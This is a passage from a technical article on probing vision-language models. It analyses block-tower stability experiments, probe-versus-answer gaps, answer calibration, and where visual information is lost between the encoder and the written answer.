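| x-only, side block | GRPO | 0.503 | 0.042 | 19.998 | 3.738 |
| x-only, side block | SFT | 0.596 | −0.06 | 20 | −5 |
| x-y, side block | GRPO | −0.264 | 0.75 | 5.396 | 19.868 |
| x-y, side block | SFT | 0.506 | −0.214 | 19.316 | 15.839 |

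These numbers come from the paper's tables, which disagree with its text in places. For the GRPO model that learned to move top blocks and then judged stability, the tables give 0.788, but the text gives 0.624, the same as for SFT. In the February 2026 preprint, the text also puts SFT ahead of GRPO on the x-y task, by 19.858 to 17.313, while the table puts GRPO ahead.

Nearly all the models came close to the maximum score on the tasks they were trained on. The two top-block tasks are the best test of transfer because both depend on the top cube's offset. A model that can output the distance needed to centre the cube could judge stability by comparing that distance with half a cube's width. Yet the models that had learned to centre the cube almost perfectly scored only 0.788 and 0.624 on stability. Some of that performance was not due to the training, since Schulze Buschoff and colleagues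 note that Qwen3-VL-8B already judged these towers better than chance beforehand and improved only slightly.

If 0.788 is the right figure, trial and error (GRPO) had a clear advantage over SFT in this comparison, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that interaction brought no benefit. Results from other models support the conclusion better. In Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model of the same family, SFT on moving the top block somewhat improved stability judgments, but GRPO did not. In the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither method improved them.

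Transfer in the other direction is also doubtful. The models trained on stability scored 10.626 and 12.170 out of 20 at moving the top block, but a model could score nearly as much by always answering 0, because any tower that started out stable would stay stable and earn most of the reward. The side-block scores help to show how much. Both models scored exactly −0.373 on that task, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every picture and left the cube where it was. Under the reward formula, −0.373 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45 units. A cube on the floor beside the tower is at least one cube's width off centre, so cubes are at most about 0.45 units wide. The top block of a stable tower is then at most 0.23 units off centre, and leaving it there earns at least 19 points. If half of the towers started out stable, always answering 0 would score between 9 and 10.

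Training transferred almost not at all between the top-block and side-block pictures, although the x-only task is the same in both apart from the larger distances in the side-block pictures. The GRPO model that had learned to move top blocks scored −0.152 on side blocks. If its answers were all readable and the towers all fell, that score means the cubes ended about 0.28 units from the ideal position, closer than the 0.45 units at which they seem to have started. Perhaps the model moved them in the right direction but not far enough, because it had never needed a large move in training. That would be a failure to extrapolate, which is milder than a failure to identify where the cube should go.

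Some of the lowest scores mainly reflect answer format. Only unreadable answers earn less than 0 in the stability task, so the average of −0.264 means that at least 26% of that model's answers were unreadable. The SFT model trained to give one number for side blocks scored −5 on the x-y task, which requires two. The GRPO model trained on the x-y task kept giving two numbers when the x-only task required one. It scored 5.396 overall but 12.772 on its readable answers, which implies that about 42% of all its answers were unreadable.

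The researchers tried several ways to increase transfer, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training for up to 48,000 steps fitted the model more tightly to its own task, and letting it reason at length before answering didn't help. They also used GRPO to train a model to move side blocks and then to judge the stability of top-block towers. It learned both tasks but could not move top blocks, even though it had learned the x-only task on side-block pictures and had seen the top-block pictures. Rephrasing the prompts in four other ways hardly changed the Qwen3-VL-8B models' scores on the trained tasks in a test on 1,000 pictures, so wording was not the main problem either.

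The models were also tested on judging stability in 100 photographs of real wooden towers. The GRPO model trained on stability scored highest, at 60%, and its SFT counterpart scored 59%. Humans averaged 65.6% on these photographs in data that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues collected in 2023. With only 100 photographs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the top score is probably better than guessing and not clearly below the human average.

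The photographs are hard for specialised networks too. They come from *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (Lerer, Gross and Fergus, 2016). The researchers stacked painted cubes by hand and found that small manufacturing faults made the towers' stability somewhat random. Their best network, trained on about 168,000 simulated towers, classified 86.5% of new simulated towers correctly but only 69.0% of the photographs. Part of the drop from 0.94 or more to 0.60 may therefore come from the difficulty of the photographs, so the whole drop cannot count as evidence that the VLM had learned a trick.

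### What the probes decoded

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fitted probes at each layer of the vision encoder and the language model, using 600 top-block pictures. They did this for the base model, which had no extra training, and for four trained versions of it. Two were trained to judge stability and two to move the top block. Each pair had one model trained with GRPO and one with SFT.

They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the pictures into ten groups of 60. For each group, they trained a probe on the other nine and tested it on that group. The final score therefore includes every picture, and each picture's prediction comes from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

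They decoded stability using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They used linear regression for the offset, with a spherical Gaussian prior that makes large weights improbable and so amounts to ridge regression.

Stability and offset were both highly decodable at every layer of the base model. The paper plots accuracy on stability as a curve on an axis from 0.70 to 1.00, and R² on offset as a curve on an axis from 0.95 to 1.00. Even with an R² of 0.95, predicted offsets would misjudge the stability of about 10% of the towers if the true offsets were spread evenly up to one cube's width on either side.

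The base model's written answers were much less accurate than the probes, but the paper gives no single figure for this probe-text gap. The base model scored above chance, so the gap is smaller than a comparison with 50% would suggest. The scoring also counts unreadable written answers as −1, so part of the gap may come from format.

Neither form of training changed decodability much, which contradicts the prediction about trial and error, but the probes' scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. The models' answers improved a great deal, with the models trained on stability reaching 0.943 and 0.969. If the image tokens were about as informative before training as afterward, the improvement must have come mainly from how the rest of the model used them.

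Further runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this. In one, the researchers trained the language model to move top blocks but left the vision encoder unchanged. The model still learned the task well, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information about the offset. The model also learned the task with adapters of rank 1, in which *M*₁ is a single column and *M*₂ a single row, so evidently a small change was enough to get the offset from the picture into the answer. This is better evidence than a probe score in one respect, because the model itself produced the number.

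### The shortcut in the pixels

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues read the results as a sign that the models "have the competence to solve either task" but do not turn it into good answers. Competence here means what a system can do in principle, as opposed to how it performs on a given test. But they suspect that stability is easy to decode simply because a few pixels along the centre line of the picture are enough to determine it.

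This follows from how they made the pictures. Apart from the colours, a top-block picture depends on only two numbers, the number of cubes *n* and the offset *x*. Imagine a flat front view in which every pixel showing a cube has the value 1 and every other pixel 0. Let *w* be the width of a cube in pixels, *A* the total number of pixels with the value 1, and *H* the number of those in the central column. The whole tower covers *n* squares of *w* by *w* pixels, so *A*/*w*² = *n*. If the top cube still covers the centre line, then *H*/*w* = *n*. If it doesn't, *H*/*w* = *n* − 1. Therefore

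*A*/*w*² − *H*/*w* = 0 for a stable tower, and 1 for an unstable one.

Both *A* and *H* are sums of pixel values, so a linear probe on such silhouettes could classify every tower correctly without any information about gravity, weight or support. The hidden states would only have to preserve which patches show a cube and which show the background, and almost any good vision encoder does that. A high probe score for stability is therefore weak evidence that the model represents stability itself.

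The same reasoning applies to the offset. Give each pixel a horizontal distance *u* from the centre line, negative to the left and positive to the right, and add up *u* over all the pixels that show a cube. The aligned cubes contribute nothing, because their left and right halves cancel. The top cube contributes its area times its offset, so

*x* = (1/*w*²) Σ *u*,

which is also linear in the pixel values. Decoding the offset thus requires no more understanding of the scene than decoding stability does.

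Stability is a physical property that the pixels along the centre line only happen to reveal in these pictures, whereas the offset, with a fixed camera, is itself a position in the picture. A probe that measures the offset from the pixels is therefore measuring the right thing, and the claim that the hidden states contain the offset still holds. This does not show that the model can judge stability, because the model would also have to compare the offset with half a cube's width and use the result to answer the question.

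The trained models are better evidence of something like unused competence. The GRPO model that learned to move top blocks scored 19.999, which puts the cube within about 0.007 units of the ideal position on average. It could state the offset almost exactly, as the move that would correct it. But it scored only 0.788 when asked about stability, and its SFT counterpart scored 0.624. These two models' moves show, without any probe, that the offset can reach their answers, but the models don't make full use of it when judging stability. We can't assume the same of the base model, which had not learned to report offsets.

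Unlike the silhouettes, cubes in real pictures have random colours, shading and some perspective. A red cube and a pale grey one stand out from the background by different amounts, which would distort the sums. A linear probe on the raw pixels might therefore do much worse than one on the hidden states, but that gap would reflect the vision encoder's ability to separate cubes of any colour from the background, which is more a matter of vision than of physics.

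How well raw pixels predict stability depends heavily on the picture set. Lerer and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the pixels of their own simulated towers, and it was right 52.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. They had varied the camera position, the lighting, the background, and the position and orientation of the blocks, so no fixed set of pixels could reveal the answer. A logistic regression on the features of GoogLeNet, an image network trained to recognise objects, reached 65.8% on the same towers, so general visual features made stability only partly readable. After further training on towers, the network reached 86.5%. GoogLeNet is much older and smaller than the encoder in Qwen3-VL, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scores on the fixed-camera towers are high in large part because those pictures vary less.

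The 2026 paper and its appendix report no probes on raw pixels or an untrained network, and no control task with arbitrary labels. New pictures could test the suspected shortcut directly. In one such picture, the bottom cube would sit 0.4*w* to the left of the centre line and the cube on top of it 0.4*w* to the right. Both cubes would cover the centre line, but the upper one would fall because their centres are 0.8*w* apart. A probe that relied on the centre line would classify this tower as stable, but one that read the relation between neighbouring cubes would not.

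### Image tokens and the question that follows them

This study's prompts put the picture before the question, so with causal attention the question cannot affect how the model encodes the image tokens. The probes therefore show that the model's general encoding of the picture contains the information needed to judge stability, but they cannot show that the model judged it.

The probe and the written answer rely on different vectors, since the probe is applied to the image tokens and the model answers from the answer position. A probe at the answer position could help show whether the offset fails to arrive there or arrives without affecting the answer, but the study reports none. The study finds that stability is decodable "everywhere throughout the model", but this includes some hidden states that cannot affect the answer, because the image tokens' hidden states at the last layer of the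 language model feed into nothing further.

The researchers compared attention from the last token of a stability question to the image tokens in the base model and in a GRPO model that had learned to move top blocks. They averaged over all the attention heads (the separate attention units) in each of the 36 layers. The maps were noisy and showed no reliable difference. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because an average can hide a change in one or two heads. The maps also show only where attention goes, and a model can attend to the same patch before and after training but extract different information from it.

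### Learning to judge after learning to move

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tested for knowledge that does not show in the model's answers. If training on one task teaches a model something useful for another, the model should learn the second task faster, even if it cannot do that task straight away. They took versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from five points in its training on moving top blocks and fine-tuned each version on stability for up to 100 steps. They fine-tuned the base model in the same way for comparison.

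After 100 steps, the accuracies on stability were:

| Earlier steps of training on moving the top block | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| 4,000 | 0.844 | 0.695 |
| 6,000 | 0.829 | 0.745 |
| 8,000 | 0.806 | 0.659 |
| 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.588 |

The base model needed 25 steps to reach the level of random guessing, whereas all the SFT models had passed it after five. Format could explain most of this early lead. The prompts ask for the answer between a pair of tags, which the SFT models had practised thousands of times. The base model had not, and it lost a point for every unreadable answer.

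After 100 steps, all of the base model's answers were readable and it was still less accurate, so format cannot explain the difference at that point. The paper does not give the base model's accuracy as a number. If it was below all ten values in the table, it was under 0.588, and the best SFT model was at least 25 points ahead. Earlier training on moving the cube must have changed that model in a way that helped with stability, even though it had shown no transfer when the researchers tested it without the extra steps.

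It is less clear what that was. It may have been a way of passing the offset to the answer position, which the model then needed only to connect to "Yes" and "No". But the models had also trained for thousands of steps on pictures of this kind, and may instead have become better at attending to the top cube or at handling simulated images. One test would be to train a model first to name the top cube's colour, with the same pictures and answer tags, and then teach it stability. If it learned just as fast, the advantage would have little to do with the offset.

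The longer the GRPO models had trained on moving the cube, the less they tended to gain from training on stability, and the last of them was only 9 points above chance. By then they were presumably so specialised that 100 steps could not redirect them. A model that learns slowly in this test may therefore still have the relevant information, and fast learning may be partly due to something else.

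## What a written answer measures, and when it understates the model

The probe-text gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the written answers, so low written accuracy widens it as much as high probe accuracy does. A model can misjudge a tower because it cannot tell whether the blocks will stay up. It can also answer wrongly because it ignores the requested format, favours one word whatever the picture shows, fails to express an amount in digits, or receives a prompt that makes it begin its reply in an unexpected way. Researchers can check for most of these causes without examining hidden states.

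### Unreadable and one-sided answers

Format errors are the easiest to find. Software that searches a reply for "Yes" or "No" usually counts anything else as wrong, and the tower study even deducted a point for an unreadable answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested text-only models on logical reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 93.2% right and the 8-billion-parameter version only 84.8%. But 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and when the rest were scored separately, 93.7% were right.

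The readable answers may not be a fair sample, since a model might stray from the format more often on hard questions. Comparing the model's output scores for the two words avoids this problem because it gives an answer for every question. By that measure, the larger model did slightly better, at 94.3% to 92.3%.

A constant bias toward one answer is harder to notice. If half of the towers are stable, a model that always answers "Yes" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. Counting how often the model gives each answer distinguishes the two cases. The bias can favor either answer, and some models have none. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), the part of the older model BLIP-2 that decides whether a caption fits an image was tested on one collection where people had confirmed which pairs matched, and it rejected 77% to 87% of the matching pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B,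 answering the same kind of question in words, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs about equally often.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model sees 100 towers, 50 of them stable, and has to say whether each one is stable. Its margin is *m* = *z*(Yes) − *z*(No), the difference between its output scores for the two words. It answers "Yes" whenever *m* is above zero. In this invented example, the margins are:

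| Margin | Stable towers | Unstable towers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 to 4 | 14 | 5 |
| above 4 | 30 | 2 |

Every margin is positive, so the model answers "Yes" 100 times and scores 50%. But the margin is wide for most stable towers and narrow for most unstable ones. Counting only the two words, "Yes" has a probability of 98% at a margin of 4 and 88% at a margin of 2. That difference is lost when the software picks the likelier word. If "Yes" instead requires a margin above 3, the model classifies 44 stable and 43 unstable towers correctly and scores 87%.

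Suppose a linear probe classifies 88 of the towers correctly. The probe-text gap is then 38 points, but the new threshold closes 37 of them. The model's output scores already contained nearly everything the probe found, so we don't need to look at the hidden layers to explain the gap.

An answer corrected in this way is called a calibrated answer. Researchers should choose the threshold on labelled pictures outside the test set, since choosing it on the test pictures would inflate the model's accuracy. If they know that half of the towers are stable, they can instead set the threshold at the median margin, without using labels. In the example, 51 margins are above 3, so the median would give almost the same result. They can also report the AUC of the margin, which is the probability that a random stable tower has a higher margin than a random unstable one. The AUC does not depend on a threshold,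 and is about 0.91 here if towers in the same row count as ties.

Calibration cannot supply missing information. If stable and unstable towers had the same distribution of margins, no threshold would do better than chance on new pictures. Calibration also cannot correct a bias that changes from picture to picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the correct count differs from the familiar one, and examined cases where a Qwen model gave the familiar number. A small neural-network probe gave the correct count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The familiar number differs between pictures, so adding a constant to the score of any one number would not correct the bias.

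With more than two possible answers, calibration adds a separate constant to the score of each. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested this on text-only models that had to call a statement true, false or unknown. On one set of 1,000 logic problems, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times. For one problem whose correct answer was "true", the scores were:

| | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
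|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
| Constant | 0 | 3.25 | 1.55 |
| After correction | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

Yan and colleagues chose the constants so that the model gave the three answers equally often on a separate set of problems. For this they had to know that the three answers were equally common, but they needed no labels, and as few as 25 problems could be enough. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. They conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning hide intact logic, which is too strong for this result. The correction fixed 371 answers but made 102 correct ones wrong. A probe at the answer position reached 83.0%, so the constants closed only a little over half of the gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's.

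### A fairer comparison

The usual comparison also gives the probe labelled examples that the model does not get. In the tower study, each probe trained on 540 labelled pictures, from which it could learn where the borderline lies, how common stable towers are and what the experimenters count as stable. The base model got a question and no examples. The probe may also use different vectors from those that produce the answer, or be given the location of the relevant object in advance.

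A fairer comparison sets an input-matched probe against a calibrated answer. Researchers fit both on the same labelled examples and test both on the same new pictures, as Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, does for shapes that a model has to match across two images. The probe-text gap then splits into two parts:

probe − written = (probe − calibrated) + (calibrated − written)

The second part measures the lean, so only the first needs to be explained in terms of hidden states. Calibration moves the threshold but keeps the model's output weights. A probe on the final hidden state at the answer position learns new weights as well as a threshold, so any advantage it has over the calibrated answer comes from combining the numbers in that state differently. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because calibration fits one parameter and the probe may fit thousands.

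Nobody knows how large the tower gap would be under this rule. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues scored the written answers without calibrating them, and their probes read the image tokens instead of the answer position.

### An audit of hidden knowledge

Claims of hidden knowledge began with text-only models. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens in which a model states its answer, and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to factual questions, once from hidden states and once from the probabilities the model gave to their words. The scores from hidden states did better by a relative 40%.

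Villuri and colleagues asked how much of such a gap would remain if the output were examined properly. They wrote out 30 patterns of logical proof for 20 topics each, giving 600 arguments. The model saw each argument once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation. They tested the probe on each pattern after training it on the other 29, so it could not succeed by recognising a pattern from training.

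The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" all 1,200 times. Its margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, but they still ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUC of 0.887. A single new threshold, fitted on the other patterns, raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe reached 89.8%, so the new threshold closed 31.0 points of the 39.8-point gap between the model's written answers and the probe. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

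Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. The examples raised accuracy to 81.4% and brought the average margin down to the threshold, while the ranking of the questions stayed broadly the same (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins came close to that, so the reasoning probably produced some answers that the scores had not contained.

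The experimenters also tested five models with three prompt wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. When the labels were meaningful words, accuracy depended mainly on how far the average margin was from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), and the ranking of the questions changed much less. With arbitrary letters as labels, the 4-billion-parameter model sometimes ranked the questions almost exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0.03. Changing the threshold can't fix that, but swapping the two labels would, and a calibration method that fits a slope as well as a threshold would do this automatically.

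Part of the probe's success had little to do with logic, presumably because many of the false conclusions sounded less plausible than the true ones. With the premises removed, a probe still distinguished true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. The experimenters therefore added a task in which an ant starts at a fixed point on a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up. The model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another walk with the same number of steps, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500, which is chance.

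Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. On walks of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was little to recover. On walks of two or three steps, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their conclusion fits their logic task, but on the short walks the margin's AUC was less than half as far above chance as the probe's.

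They also examined the more common experiment, in which a model writes a free-form answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They compared the probe with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text, including its length, format and completeness. When they graded answers by keyword matching, the classifier's AUC was 0.870 and the probe's was 0.856. When two leading language models graded the answers strictly, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot by reading them.

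A probe that predicts errors in free text may therefore be detecting bad writing, so its success doesn't show that the model has a better answer inside. The result does not refute the earlier studies, because short factual answers probably offer fewer such cues and Gekhman and colleagues had already compared hidden states with output probabilities. The audit was also limited to text-only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its numbers may not carry over to models shown pictures of towers.

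### When the prompt asks for something else

Comparing output scores is unreliable if the model was not about to give its answer. Some evaluators tell the model to reason step by step but read the scores for the answer letters before it has written any reasoning. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) tested this practice with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures.

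Adding "Let me think step by step." lowered accuracy from 80.76% to 45.48%. With this instruction, the model chose the first option about 94% of the time, even after the experimenters shuffled the options. The instruction made the model likely to begin with a word such as "First" or "Let". On the questions with pictures, the answer letters had a combined probability of about 1.5 in a billion, a fourteenth of their already tiny probability without the instruction.

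The same final hidden state still contained the information, since a linear probe on it got 78.94% right. When the model was allowed to finish its reasoning, it scored 75.24%, or about 79% if 215 unreadable replies are excluded instead of counted as errors. The experimenters did not try adding a constant to each letter's score, so it remains unclear how much of the loss came from a constant bias towards "A".

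The effect varies widely. The same model lost 54 points on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, but gained almost 6 on the MMBench benchmark. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with pictures. Replacing the instruction with the single word "Reasoning:" lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ScienceQA score by less than 4 points. A simple safeguard is to check the scores against what the model writes when allowed to finish its answer, as the 2025 tower study did for "Yes" and "No".

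### From an amount to a number

Some models can judge an amount that they cannot write as a number. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small VLM from scratch to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. Shown 50 to 99 stones, it never wrote the correct number. But when asked whether a picture had as many stones as a row of text had characters, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking for a comparison instead of a number can therefore detect this kind of failure.

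Pang and colleagues also report that a linear probe recovered the exact count for up to 120 stones. But the probe only detected whether each position held a black stone, and the researchers added up its outputs to get the count. This shows that the vision encoder registered every stone, but not that the model had a total.

Shkolnikov (2026) trained linear probes to predict how far each of the five fingers was bent in photographs of hands, and compared the predictions with written estimates. The headline average errors are 6.1 degrees for the best probe, 20.0 for the best written answers, and 6.5 for written answers after fine-tuning on 2,000 images. Each figure comes from a different model, and the probe's comes from SigLIP 2, a vision encoder that cannot produce text.

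| Model | Linear probe | Best written answers | Written answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 6.14° | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.28° | 20.0° | 7.45° |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.59° | not reported | 6.51° |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's written answers had an error of 20.0 degrees, 2.7 times that of the probe, even with three worked examples in the prompt. Without the examples the error was 39.3 degrees, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 139.3 degrees, often because the model gave angles that no finger can reach.

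Even an error of 20.0 degrees is worse than ignoring the picture and always giving each finger's average angle. The angles had a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees for the thumb and 13 to 16 for the other fingers, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, that rule would produce an error of only 9 to 11 degrees. The model may have misjudged how large these angles usually are, or how Shkolnikov defined them. The probe could learn both from its 6,400 labelled images. Fitting a straight line from the stated angles to the true ones would be the numerical counterpart of a calibrated answer. Shkolnikov does not report such a fit, so the written answers may have contained more information about the hands than their error suggests.

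### Does fine-tuning release knowledge or teach it?

Shkolnikov fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the same method the tower study used for its adapters. LoRA adds two thin matrices to each layer. *M*₂ reduces the layer's input to *r* numbers, and *M*₁ expands them to the size of the output. The rank, *r*, was 16 in both studies. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at this rank adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

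Shkolnikov argues that the models already encoded the angles and that LoRA only gave them a way to state the result. The fine-tuned models' answers had about the same average error as a probe on the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning used fewer than a third as many images as the probe. For Qwen, however, R² was 0.435 for the probe and only 0.299 for the fine-tuned answers, so the match is looser than the average error suggests. About 9% of Qwen's fine-tuned answers were off by more than 20 degrees.

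His layer-by-layer measurements of Gemma 3 suggest that fine-tuning also taught the model something. The adapter made the angles easier to decode at all ten layers he tested. R² rose only from 0.505 to 0.530 at layer 0, but from 0.197 to 0.314 at layer 28. So training changed what the deeper layers computed as well as how the model put its result into words. Perhaps the original model had the information early on but lost most of it in later layers, and fine-tuning taught it to keep more, in which case both descriptions are partly right.

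Training only the output layer gives a clearer answer, because the hidden states entering that layer stay the same and the training cannot add information to them. Li and colleagues trained an adapter on this layer alone, using 3,000 examples, and accuracy with the reasoning instruction rose from 45.48% to 70.90%. The training did still use labelled answers to find better output weights, much as a probe does.

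Another useful control would be to fine-tune a model on the same hand photographs with the angles shuffled between them. The model would learn the format, the units and the usual range, but nothing about how a bent finger looks. If a model trained on the true angles improved more, the extra improvement would have to come from linking the picture to the angle. The same control for towers would separate learning to answer "Yes" and "No" in the right format and proportion from learning which towers fall.

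### Real ignorance

A model probably lacks the information if probes can't find it and the model's answers stay at chance even with calibrated output scores, a reworded prompt and room to reason. The longer grid walks come close to this case. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the information is missing when VLMs wrongly answer questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. For each wrong answer, a probe looked for evidence of the correct one in the image tokens. The evidence was missing in an estimated 15.6% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 30.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, the paper puts the shares at no more than 22.5% and 39.0%.

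These estimates come from a privileged probe, which was given the object's location, so some of the errors counted as unused evidence may be failures to find the object. A model may also lack the relevant information more often when it judges a tower with several displaced blocks than when it judges an object's colour, because the tower requires it to combine several positions, while colour is visible in a single patch.

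## Where between picture and answer the information is lost

When a VLM misjudges a tower of blocks, the error may arise at any stage between the image and the answer. The vision encoder may not capture how far the top block sticks out, or the language model may receive the offset but not use it. To locate the source of the error, researchers train probes at several points in the model and look for a drop in the probes' scores. But a drop can have more than one cause, and studies using this method have so far traced the error to different parts of the model.

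### What a loss at each stage would look like

Information from the picture passes through the encoder and the connector, enters the language model as image tokens, moves to the answer position, and finally affects the output scores. A loss at each point would leave its own pattern:

| Place | Pattern of results if the information is lost there |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | A good reader of the pixels succeeds, but probes on the encoder's output fail, as do all later ones |
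| Connector | Probes succeed on the encoder's output and fail on the connector's |
| Image tokens in the language model | Probes succeed on the connector's output, but the score falls over the next layers and never rises at any later token |
| Later layers, where information moves to the text | Probes on the image tokens keep succeeding, but probes at the answer position fail at every layer |
| Answer position | Probes there succeed in the middle layers and fail by the last one |
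| Output scores | A probe on the final hidden state at the answer position succeeds, but the written answer is wrong |

The table assumes that each stage computes its vectors only from those of the previous stage. If a fact about the picture is missing from every vector at one stage, later stages cannot restore it, so probes for it should fail from that stage on. Some models, however, have a second route. In the Qwen3-VL family, features from three intermediate encoder layers go straight into the first three layers of the language model, where they can supply information that the connector's output lacks.

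A falling score on the image tokens can also be harmless. Once attention has copied the offset to the answer position, the image tokens no longer need to contain it, so losing it from them matters only if that happens before the transfer.

If the final hidden state at the answer position contains the information but the written answer is still wrong, a calibrated answer helps show whether the model was biased toward one answer or its output weights poorly match how that state encodes the information.

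### A lower score without any loss

Suppose the image tokens at one layer contain both the top block's offset *x* and its distance from the centre |*x*|, and the next layer keeps only *x*. The accuracy of a linear probe for stability would fall from nearly 100% to chance. No information about stability has been lost, because a later layer could compute |*x*| again from *x*. A nonlinear probe would show this by succeeding at both layers.

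Averaging can mislead in a similar way. Many probes receive the average of the image tokens, and two tokens with the values 3 and −3 have the same average as two zeros. If the connector squares each value, the averages become 9 and 0. A probe on the averages would then do better after the connector than before it, although the connector cannot add information about the picture. Other values and transformations could make the score fall instead.

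A drop in a probe's score is stronger evidence that information was lost if the drop persists when the probe is more powerful, has access to the separate tokens, and is trained on more examples. If the score recovers at a later layer, the information either survived in another form or arrived by another route.

### Encoder and connector

Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, followed information about physics through nine open VLMs with 0.5 to 78 billion parameters. They used GRASP, a set of 4,096 simulated videos of 16 kinds of scene. Half of the videos break the laws of physics; in one, a ball rolls up a ramp without slowing down. The models had to classify each video as plausible or implausible. Their average accuracy never exceeded 54%, while people reach about 80%.

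The scores behind these averages vary widely between scenes. The largest InternVL 2.5 model scored 97.7% on one scene about gravity and support. One such score raises a 16-scene average by 3 points, about the best models' entire lead over chance.

Small neural-network probes, given the average of each video's vision vectors, did much better than the written answers. They reached 85.0% for the largest InternVL model, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model and 70.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is not the bottleneck.

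The 85.0% is harder to interpret because of how they split the videos. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and don't mention keeping related videos together. If the split was random, the test videos come from the same 16 kinds of scene as the training videos. The encoder's vectors cluster clearly by scene, so a probe with a hidden layer could identify the scene and apply a rule that works only there. For example, it could label a video "impossible" because a ball hangs in mid-air in one kind of scene, or because a ball is in the wrong place behind a screen in another. Near-copies split between the training and test sets would make the task even easier.

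This inflates the result only if the claim is that the encoder represents physical plausibility in general. A probe that learned 16 separate rules would still show that the encoder registers the telling details, such as where the ball ends up. Training the probe on 15 kinds of scene and testing it on the 16th would test the broader claim.

On IntPhys 2, a set of more realistic videos, every probe was at chance, on both the vision vectors and the language model's vectors. By the table, this points to the encoder, but weak probes or missing frames could also explain it. Ballout and colleagues had only 1,012 of these videos, which leaves about 810 for training and 100 for testing, and their probes received only averaged vectors. The models also received one frame per second, so brief events may have been missing from the input. The videos do contain the information, since Punzo and colleagues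 got well above chance on IntPhys 2 with a different encoder and fewer training clips, using attentive probes that received all the vectors separately.

A 2026 test with coloured blocks shows how easily a weak probe can lead researchers to blame the encoder. Each object consists of 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours, and the model is given views from two opposite sides. It must count the cubes of each of 12 colours, and all 12 counts must be right. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, the best of 16 models 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, 3.0%.

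The first probes were ridge regressions on averaged encoder vectors, trained on about 80 objects at a time. They got all 12 counts right for at most 3.5% of objects, about as rarely as the models themselves. With 900 objects, the same kind of probe reached 21.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The next probe was a small network that uses attention to select and combine the separate tokens, then outputs 12 counts. It was trained on 800 generated objects, with 100 more used to decide when to stop training. On the 100 test objects, it got all 12 counts right for 61.7% from the encoder's output and 65.0% from the connector's output, which is what the language model receives.

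The connector therefore lost nothing that this probe could detect, although it cut the tokens per view from 676 to 169. At the connector's output, the score rose from 28.0% with 200 training objects to 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800, and it would probably have kept rising with more.

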